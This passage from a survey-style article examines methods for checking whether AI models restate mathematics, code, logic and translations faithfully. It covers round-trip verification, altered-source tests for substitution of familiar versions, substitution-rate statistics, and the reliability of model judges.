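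Meek and colleagues accept "stronger" statements as reasonable formalisations. That suits someone who wants to use a theorem, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what a file states. Buzzard's false formula implies Fermat's Last Theorem, because it makes the same claim about positive integers and a further claim about 0, so it would count as a stronger Lean version of the theorem. A complete Lean proof would rule this case out, but the judges see only the statement. The questions work well in the opposite direction. If the formula is the source and the English describes Fermat's theorem, the English does not imply the formula, so the verdict is "different".

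The researchers audited three large formalisation projects in two ways. One judge compared each Lean statement directly with the prose. For the round trip, a model that had not seen the prose translated the Lean into English, and a judge from a different model family compared that translation with the prose.

| | OpenMath | M2F | RepoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Different" according to the direct judge (%) | 42 | 25 | 18 |
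| "Different" according to the round trip (%) | 40 | 26 | 19 |
| Statements on which the two methods agree (%) | 72.6 | 74.7 | 78.4 |

The totals are almost the same, but the two methods often flagged different statements. Going by the figures, both methods flagged 26 of the 95 OpenMath statements, the direct judge alone flagged 14 and the round trip alone flagged 12. For RepoProver, two judges flagging statements at random at these rates would agree about 70% of the time. Meek and colleagues argue that the agreement makes the rates less likely to be an artefact of the judges. The agreement supports the overall rates better than the verdict on any one statement. Two of the researchers checked 20 of the direct judge's verdicts and agreed with 18, but they did not check the round trip in this way.

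The researchers gave the blind model the name of each Lean statement and told it to write the mathematics "as it would appear in a textbook". Both details could have pushed it towards familiar theorems, although the researchers also told it not to add or drop conditions. They did not test the effect of any of these choices.

In the confirmed faults, the Lean version typically covered only part of a textbook statement, added a condition or handled only some cases. Most were not substitutions. The OpenMath project formalised a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers, so there may have been few better-known versions to substitute.

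### Formalising a text twice

All the checks so far end with a model comparing two texts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces that comparison with a logical test. A model translates a legal rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. Each step is a separate call given only the previous step's output. A *solver*, a program for reasoning about logical formulas, then searches for a situation in which the two formulas give different answers. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

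The test is exact, but the solver never sees the original rule. Suppose a rule tells drivers to stay 300 feet behind a fire engine, while a better-known rule says 500 feet. A model could substitute the familiar distance at any of the three steps:

| Step at which 300 becomes 500 | First formula | English | Second formula | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 300 | Equivalent |
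| Translation into the first formula | 500 | 500 | 500 | Equivalent |
| Translation back into English | 300 | 500 | 500 | Different |
| Translation into the second formula | 300 | 300 | 500 | Different |

The substitution in the first formula matters most because people will use that formula. The check misses it because the later steps faithfully restate the wrong rule. The two substitutions that the solver catches occurred in the check itself, when the first formula was correct. In general, if the last two steps work perfectly, the formulas match regardless of any error in the first step. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't guarantee faithfulness, giving the example of a condition that is lost in the first step and so never reaches the later ones.

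A mismatch can still be a useful warning if rules that are hard to translate cause trouble at every step. The researchers tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the formulas differed, a model decided which step had gone wrong first, then redid it and the later steps, up to three times. To measure faithfulness separately, the researchers had a small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation, and they counted *drift* when it classed the two as contradictory or unrelated.

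| (all figures in %) | Formulas equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | Drift among equivalent rules | Drift among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7 | 85.3 | 9.4 | 13.6 |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3 | 82.7 | 13.7 | 34.6 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 85.7 | 24.2 | 45.5 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1 | 78.9 | 20.0 | 37.5 |

After repair, rules that failed the solver's test drifted about 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, though the failing groups had only 11 to 26 rules each. Before any repair, 24% of failing rules and 15% of passing rules drifted, so the repairs did not create the gap.

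A small human check suggests that many alarms were false. One of the researchers read 25 rules with their first formulas, without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with the fire engine example, where the solver raises an alarm over a correct formula.

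The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions. Others had nested conditions, or limits that depended on another quantity. A back-translation might restate an exception as a positive rule, and the next step would then reverse its meaning.

Working out which step has failed is also difficult. When prompted to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault, GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. Amrollahi and colleagues then had it diagnose cases again, considering all the steps together. On those cases, the share attributed to the first translation fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. The instructions evidently affected these diagnoses more than the errors did. Using Claude for the diagnoses and GPT for everything else raised the share of equivalent formulas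 to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

### Comparing a formula with the grammar of a sentence

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives stronger evidence that errors at the first step survive a formal round trip. Its program checks translations of English sentences into logical formulas without translating the formulas back. A hand-built grammar of English gives the possible meanings of each sentence, fixed rules turn each meaning into a formula, and a solver checks whether any of these formulas is equivalent to the translation.

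"Every student read a book", for example, may mean that all the students read the same book, or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. FOL-Proof accepts either reading. If the grammar or the solver cannot settle a case, the program gives no verdict.

Clark and Katz compared FOL-Proof with other methods on formulas that were either correct or contained one planted error. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are existing collections of reasoning exercises in simple English. LongFaithCheck is a new set with longer sentences, which the two researchers built to be difficult. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of correct formulas accepted and the second is the share of faulty ones rejected:

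| Accepted / rejected (%) | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Direct judge | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
| Round trip from formula to English to formula | 90.3 / 22.0 | 94.2 / 16.0 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| Back-translation compared with the sentence, clause by clause | 53.0 / 86.3 | 97.7 / 97.6 | 59.1 / 68.4 |

The formal round trip starts from the formula being tested and doesn't use the original sentence. On the two easier collections, it accepted most formulas, including about 80% of the faulty ones, because the models could usually translate a wrong formula into English and back without changing it. On the longer sentences, the models translated poorly, so the method rejected almost every formula, right or wrong. In both cases it measured how well the models could translate the formula, which is weak evidence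 of whether the formula matched the sentence.

Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence worked much better on PrOntoQA, but not on the other two collections. The models were also small, with around 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the methods were adaptations of published systems. Larger models would probably complete more round trips on long sentences, but they would probably also carry more faulty formulas through unchanged.

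Despite its perfect scores, FOL-Proof accepted 78% of the full set of correct ProofWriter translations and gave no verdict on the rest. When Clark and Katz used it to screen every premise and question before a reasoning program answered, all the answers were right, but the reasoning program could answer only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions. Each collection needed its own conventions for turning grammar into logic. FOL-Proof can also accept readings that few people would intend, such as taking some sentences of the form "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P. It is far from able to handle a mathematical paper, with its symbols and its definitions spread over many pages.

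### Round trips between human languages

Translators checked their work by translating it back long before anyone did the same with formulas. No solver can compare texts in different human languages, so the check usually ends with two texts in the starting language. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and, in a separate request, translate each result back. Three other models scored how much of the meaning remained.

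This design avoids the need for a judge who knows Fijian or Dzongkha, but it doesn't separate errors in the translation from errors in translating back. One common failure was losing track of who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" could come back as "the concerns were dismissed". The model may have left the woman out of the translation, or it may have translated the sentence correctly and left her out when translating it back. The score is the same in both cases, but a reader of the translation would be missing information only in the first.

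Errors in the two directions can also cancel out. Burkert and colleagues cite Somers's 2005 objection that a bad translation can come back as a perfect copy of the source, and a good one can come back garbled. The first problem is worse with familiar texts. A model can mistranslate a famous sentence, then recognise the damaged version and write out the famous English from memory, so that the round trip looks flawless. Bloomz, the model that had memorised its test sentences, similarly reproduced their translations from memory when given garbled sources.

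Translating back can make a faithful translation look wrong when the source is an altered version of a famous sentence. If someone changes one word, a model may translate the change correctly but restore the usual word when translating back, so the result doesn't match the source.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, defend round-trip translation as a way to compare models. Their round trips pass through four languages before returning to English. In a separate comparison across seven widely used languages, round-trip scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings, although the comparison included only six model versions. They agree that a correct round trip does not prove that the intermediate translations were correct.

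They also tested 480 cases designed to be difficult, with idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone, and the models ranked in much the same order as before. Skorobogat and colleagues report that models told to translate faithfully tended to reproduce awkward wording, which is some evidence that they don't silently correct the text when translating it back. But awkward phrases don't test whether a model would restore the wording of a famous original, and a stable ranking doesn't show that any particular translation is right.

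Someone who reads the intermediate language can tell which of the two translations caused a change. Burkert and colleagues kept both translations of every sentence, so a Fijian speaker could still check whether the woman dropped out of the sentence in the translation into Fijian or in the translation out of it.

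## Measuring how often models substitute another source

Back-translation can catch a single bad restatement, but counting its mismatches doesn't show how often models substitute another source. An altered-source test measures this rate more directly by changing one detail of a well-known source and checking whether the restatement changes too.

### Designing an altered-source test

Leap years make a convenient example. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. In Python, the rule is

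`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

where `%` gives the remainder after division. If a researcher changes 400 to 300, the program looks almost the same but treats 2000 as an ordinary year and 2100 as a leap year.

A test built from such examples has five steps:

1. Choose sources that the model knows well. Fascendini and colleagues checked this for riddles by giving a model the first part and asking it to continue word for word.
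2. Make one change to each source that alters its meaning.
3. Verify the change. For a program, run both versions on an input where they should differ. For a theorem, find a case that satisfies one version but not the other. For ordinary prose, ask people whether the meaning has changed.
4. Ask for renderings of the original and the altered version in separate sessions, with the same prompt.
5. Sort each rendering of an altered source into the five outcomes.

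The altered leap-year program requires century years to be divisible by 300 instead of 400. A restatement that gives the rule as 300 is a report, and one that adds that the author probably meant 400 is a report with a correction. Giving the rule as 400 is a substitution, while giving it as 500 is an ordinary error. "Century years follow a special rule" is an omission. Saying only that the program identifies leap years is also a substitution, because that is true only of the original program.

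Graders should judge whether a restatement fits each version of the source without knowing which version the model received. They should also ignore whether the restatement is true. The annotators in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* judged only whether a Lean translation matched its source's meaning, so a translation that kept a gap in the source's reasoning passed. They saw the outputs in random order, with no sign of which method had produced them.

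The renderings of the original sources serve as a control. If a model also gets the real leap-year rule wrong, its mistake on the altered program may not come from familiarity with that rule. Meaning-preserving edits, like those in the claimcheck test, are another control, since they show whether the model's account changes even when the meaning stays the same.

### Two substitution rates

Let N be the number of altered sources, S the number of substitutions and O the number of omissions. Two rates are worth reporting:

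$$\frac{S}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{S}{N-O}.$$

Suppose that a model restates 150 altered sources and produces 100 reports (with or without a correction), 20 omissions, 25 substitutions and 5 other errors:

| Renderings counted | Calculation | Substitution rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25/150 | 16.7% | 11.6–23.4% |
| All except omissions | 25/130 | 19.2% | 13.4–26.8% |

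S/N estimates how likely the model is to describe the familiar version when a user gives it a source of this kind. S/(N − O) shows how often it does so when it doesn't leave out the changed detail.

The difference matters most when one model writes shorter restatements than another. If a second model omits the detail in 100 of the 150 cases and substitutes in 15, its S/N is only 10%, but its S/(N − O) is 30%. It looks safer by S/N mainly because it omits the detail so often.

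The confidence intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which Zhang and colleagues also use for their comparisons with human reviewers. If p is the observed rate and n the number of renderings counted, the interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Even if the model had made no substitutions in 150 attempts, the interval would extend up to 2.5%. Asking for ten renderings of each source would not produce 1,500 independent results, because a source that misleads a model once is likely to mislead it again. More sources narrow the interval more reliably than more repetitions.

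Neither rate measures how often substitutions occur in everyday use, where most sources don't resemble another source closely enough to mislead a model. If 2% of the documents in an office differed from a familiar version in the way the test sources do, a substitution rate of 16.7% for those documents would mean about one substitution in every 300 restatements overall.

### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar sources

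A high substitution rate does not prove that memory is the cause. A model can restore a changed number because the surrounding text implies the original, as with the altered proofs that Gui and colleagues used. A misleading function name can also cause a substitution.

To isolate the effect of memory, the test also needs unfamiliar sources. A researcher could invent a calendar for a fictional planet, write a program that calculates its leap years, and change one number in the program. The model has never seen the original program, so it can restore the original number only by chance or by inferring it from other clues. If the familiar programs have names and comments that hint at the original number, the invented ones need them too.

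The two sets must also be equally difficult. They should have similar lengths, structures and kinds of change, and the model should restate the unaltered versions of both equally well. Otherwise the gap may reflect difficulty instead of memory. This probably happened when o3-mini named artificial molecules better from canonical strings than from randomised ones.

Suppose the model in the invented test also restores the original detail in 9 of 150 unfamiliar sources, or 6.0%. The rate for familiar sources is 10.7 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6 to 17.7 points. If the sets are otherwise equal, familiarity accounts for about 16 of the 25 substitutions. If the model had restored 25 details in each set, the test would have provided no evidence that memory of particular sources contributed.

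### What overlap and similarity scores miss

Scores that compare a restatement with a reference are easy to compute but poorly suited to measuring substitution. When the model is given an altered source but the reference describes the original, as in Tan and colleagues' test with altered names and numbers, substituting the original raises the score and restating the altered source faithfully lowers it.

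Writing a new reference for the altered source does not fix the problem. Take a 40-word rendering that matches the new reference except that it has 400 where the reference has 300. All but one of its single words match, as do 37 of its 39 two-word sequences, 35 of its 38 three-word sequences and 33 of its 37 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is

$$100 \times \left(\frac{39}{40}\times\frac{37}{39}\times\frac{35}{38}\times\frac{33}{37}\right)^{1/4} \approx 93.$$

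A faithful paraphrase could easily score half as much. Swapping "for every" and "there is" in a theorem also changes little in the text besides the order of a few words.

Other similarity scores compare meanings instead of exact words, but they can still miss a changed sign or number because the topic and most of the content stay the same. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores with ratings of how accurately summaries described computer programs. The scores included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap, and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. For Python programs, these three had average correlations with the ratings of between 0.005 and 0.041, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For Java, the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.18. BERTScore tended to give high scores even to inaccurate summaries, and ROUGE gave low scores even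 to accurate ones.

COMET-KIWI, a relative of COMET, estimates translation quality from the source and the translation, without a reference translation. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, used it to measure faithfulness in translations of 106 novels from 16 languages. They compared human translations with those by Google Translate and TranslateGemma, an open translation model. Paragraphs whose grammar was more like that of original English prose scored slightly lower for faithfulness, with a correlation of −0.08 after adjusting for length.

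To validate COMET-KIWI, Griebel and Underwood translated TranslateGemma's English back into the source language. They measured how similar the result was to the original using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Paragraphs with higher COMET-KIWI scores had back-translations that were more similar to the original.

This suggests that COMET-KIWI can distinguish good translations from poor ones overall. But Griebel and Underwood did not compare its scores with human ratings of these paragraphs, and they did not alter any sources. A translation that restored one familiar word could score well on both measures.

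They also removed pairs of paragraphs with low similarity before the analysis. This was sensible for their purposes, since over 93% of a sample of 30 such pairs were misaligned. In a test for substitution, however, the same filter could remove restatements of an entirely different text.

### Checking code summaries sentence by sentence

ReFEree, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, splits a summary of a program into sentences and has a model check each one for four types of error. The model also receives the definitions of functions and other items that the program uses from elsewhere in the project. To choose the error types, three people examined 300 summaries written by three models. They found 384 errors:

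| Error | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong account of what the code does | 35 |
| Irrelevant or unsupported content | 33 |
| Wrong type of variable or returned value | 15 |
| Wrong name | 14 |
| Other | 3 |

ReFEree leaves out the "other" group. If a summary has n sentences and the model finds E errors, counting each type at most once per sentence, the score is

$$1 - \frac{E}{4n}.$$

A ten-sentence summary with one error therefore scores 0.975. For finding substitutions, the verdicts on individual sentences are more useful than this average.

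With GPT-4.1-mini as the checker, ReFEree's scores correlated with the ratings at an average of 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java. The best earlier method reached 0.40 and 0.41. Without information from the rest of the project, ReFEree's correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.44, which suggests that much of its advantage came from using more of the source. Its verdicts on single sentences matched the labels about 93% of the time.

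These figures measure agreement with people only indirectly. ChatGPT, prompted to play three different roles, first proposed the ratings and labels, and three people then kept or changed them. The prompts for labelling sentences closely resembled ReFEree's own, so some of the agreement may be between two models. Bae and colleagues also collected labels from people who saw no suggestions from ChatGPT, and these matched the assisted labels 89.5% of the time.

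A more serious limitation for measuring substitution is that the errors in the test data were deliberate. Ordinary summaries contained too few errors, so Bae and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write 2,055 summaries with at least one false sentence each. These errors may differ from natural substitutions, in which a model gives a coherent account of a real algorithm without being asked to write anything false. Checkers that find planted errors may do worse on such accounts.

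ReFEree also has no category for when a model describes a familiar program instead of the one it was given. It would label "divisible by 400" as an incorrect description of the code, and someone would have to compare the sentence with the original program to identify the substitution. The mutation study of code summaries had natural explanations of altered programs, but it counted omissions and substitutions together.

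### Planted errors in translations into Lean

Two collections from 2026 contain planted errors in mathematics. Both test translation from English into Lean, so their error rates may not apply to translation from Lean into English.

For DriftBench, Mohammad and Sheikh started with correct pairs of English and Lean statements and used fixed rules to plant errors in the Lean, for example by swapping quantifiers or dropping a condition. Because they know what each rule changed, they can measure how many of the errors a checking method finds. They report 2,183 pairs, although their breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132.

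They set most of the methods to raise false alarms on about 3% of faithful pairs:

| Method | Faulty translations detected (%) |
|---|---|
| BLEU comparison with a correct Lean version | 30.1 |
| Attempting to prove the Lean statement | 41.2 |
| Translating back into English | 58.9 |
| Model judging both texts | 63.3 |
| Mohammad and Sheikh's method | 89.6 |

The method generates related statements, some that should follow from the theorem and some that should not, and tests them against the Lean version. It does better than a judge because it checks consequences instead of comparing wording. The judge had the most trouble with errors in the types of mathematical objects, finding 42% of them, compared with 74% of quantifier errors.

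DriftBench measures how well checkers find planted errors, but not how often translators make errors. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than those a model makes itself. Two experts labelled a separate set of 384 pairs in which a model wrote the Lean statements. Corrected for chance, agreement with the experts was 0.77 for Mohammad and Sheikh's method and 0.58 for a judge. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

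In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the English instead, which makes their test much closer to an altered-source test. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to math problems and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it false. Eight models then translated the original and altered steps into Lean. A separate program, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried both to prove and to disprove each translation. If the English is false but the program proves the Lean version, the translation cannot be faithful.

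Cornish and colleagues checked the changes with three models, which classified 97.8% of them as having made the step invalid. Four people labelled a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's classification on 95.9%. Excluding changes that the models classified as ineffective altered the main results by at most one percentage point.

All four models trained for formalisation often turned false steps into provable statements, which Cornish and colleagues call "silent correction". The general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so significantly less. Goedel, the specialised model that best translated correct steps, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs.

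Goedel's rate may be high partly because the denominator includes steps for which a model produced no valid Lean. Goedel was the only specialised model that failed to produce valid Lean for less than 10% of the harder steps, so it had more chances than the other specialised models to write something provable. This does not explain why the general-purpose models had lower rates, since they generally failed less often than the specialised ones.

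A silent correction in FaithformBench is not always a substitution. In one altered step, a 45 had become 51. The step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, but the model Kimina translated it with x as a natural number, and no natural number satisfies that equation. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could accept the false conclusion. The translation describes neither the altered step nor the original, so it is an ordinary error in the five-way classification.

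The method also misses errors when a model replaces one false statement with another, or when the prover fails to prove a true one. FaithformBench therefore gives a lower bound on how often translations are unfaithful, but neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often models substitute another statement. It also has no matched set of unfamiliar problems to test whether memory was responsible.

How researchers alter the steps can affect the result. When Cornish and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's edits with simple rules, such as changing the last number, the share of altered steps for which Goedel produced a provable translation rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder problems. They think the cruder errors were easier to notice and correct. But the rules sometimes left a step true, for instance by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", and a provable translation of such a step is faithful.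 The other specialised models' rates rose by at most 5 points, so these true steps probably explain only part of Goedel's increase.

### Judges that see both texts

A theorem prover can only handle formal statements, so most tests rely on people or models to compare a source with its restatement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, do this for translations from English into Lean. Their test accepts a translation if it compiles and both models rate its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

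They tested this rule on Aristotle's translations of randomly chosen textbook statements. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%, 95% confidence interval 81.6–96.3%). The rule was more reliable when it accepted a translation than when it rejected one. Reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections. Six of the 13 rejected translations had failed to compile, and reviewers agreed that 4 of the other 7 were unfaithful.

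Gemini, the second judge, added little, since it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

One of their examples shows how a judge can read a familiar meaning into a formal statement. In the English statement, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Mathlib defines their inverse as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the Lean version's conditions without containing the identity. Gemini gave the Lean translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so people can make the same mistake.

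Judges can also be inconsistent. For nine pairs of translations that Lean proved equivalent, GPT-5.2 gave the two translations different grades. In one case it gave grades of 10 and 2 to nearly identical translations.

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let r be the share of renderings that the judge rejects, f the share of faithful renderings it wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones it wrongly accepts. Rearranging a relation that Zhang and colleagues give, the true share of unfaithful renderings is

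$$e = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

If a judge rejects 20% of renderings, and it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, about 12.5% are actually unfaithful. If it rejects only 10%, every rejection could be a false alarm. This correction works only if the error rates hold for the model under test. Rates measured on an older model's obvious mistakes may not hold for a newer model's subtle ones.

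A model may also reach the correct overall verdict for the wrong reason. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked models to match each phrase of an English statement with the corresponding Lean and mark any discrepancies. Experts had done the same for 460 pairs. The verdicts implied by GPT-6 Astra's markings were correct 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs. But its F1 score for locating the faults was 47.8 out of 100, and it found every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty pairs.

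An altered-source test needs to identify where a rendering is wrong as well as whether it is, because a judge may reject it for a flaw unrelated to the altered detail. Asking directly whether the model restored the familiar detail is safer than asking whether the whole rendering is faithful. If the detail is a single word or number, a program can compare the rendering with the original and altered versions, as the error classes in FaithC4 do.

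### Whether judges share the writer's memory

A judge that has seen the familiar version may make the same mistake as the model it is checking. GPT-5.2 may have done this when it preferred a translation that silently corrected one false textbook statement to a literal translation.

Feng and colleagues found a related problem when they withheld the context needed to interpret a statement. In 85 cases, the remaining text allowed both a faithful and an unfaithful reading, so the right answer was "undecidable". GPT-6 Astra gave that answer only 28.2% of the time. When the context specified either reading, the model judged nearly all the cases correctly, so it could understand both. Without the context, it usually supplied an assumption. This shows that judges fill gaps, but not that they fill them from a familiar text.

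More direct evidence comes from models used as judges to mark answers to factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the official answers with different ones and asked models to mark responses against the replacements. The judges often did not use a replacement that contradicted their memory. When the replacement agreed with their memory, they marked almost as accurately as with the original answer. They could evidently follow the marking instructions, so the conflict with memory seems to have caused the failures.

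*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when its marks differed from human annotators'. The paper suggests that stronger models may have the same problem or a worse one, citing evidence that conflicting information disrupted GPT-5.2's answers from memory more than other models'. But this disruption is a different weakness from ignoring an official answer.

Neither study tested judges on restatements, but a judge in an altered-source test faces a similar conflict. It is instructed to treat 300 as the correct number in the leap-year rule, but it has learned that the number is 400. A judge from another company has probably learned the same rule.

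Researchers can measure this bias with material they already have. They can pair each altered source with a faithful restatement of the original, so that every pair is a known substitution. A judge that misses more of these pairs for real calendars than for invented ones is probably relying on memory, and it will underestimate the substitution rate for the most familiar sources.
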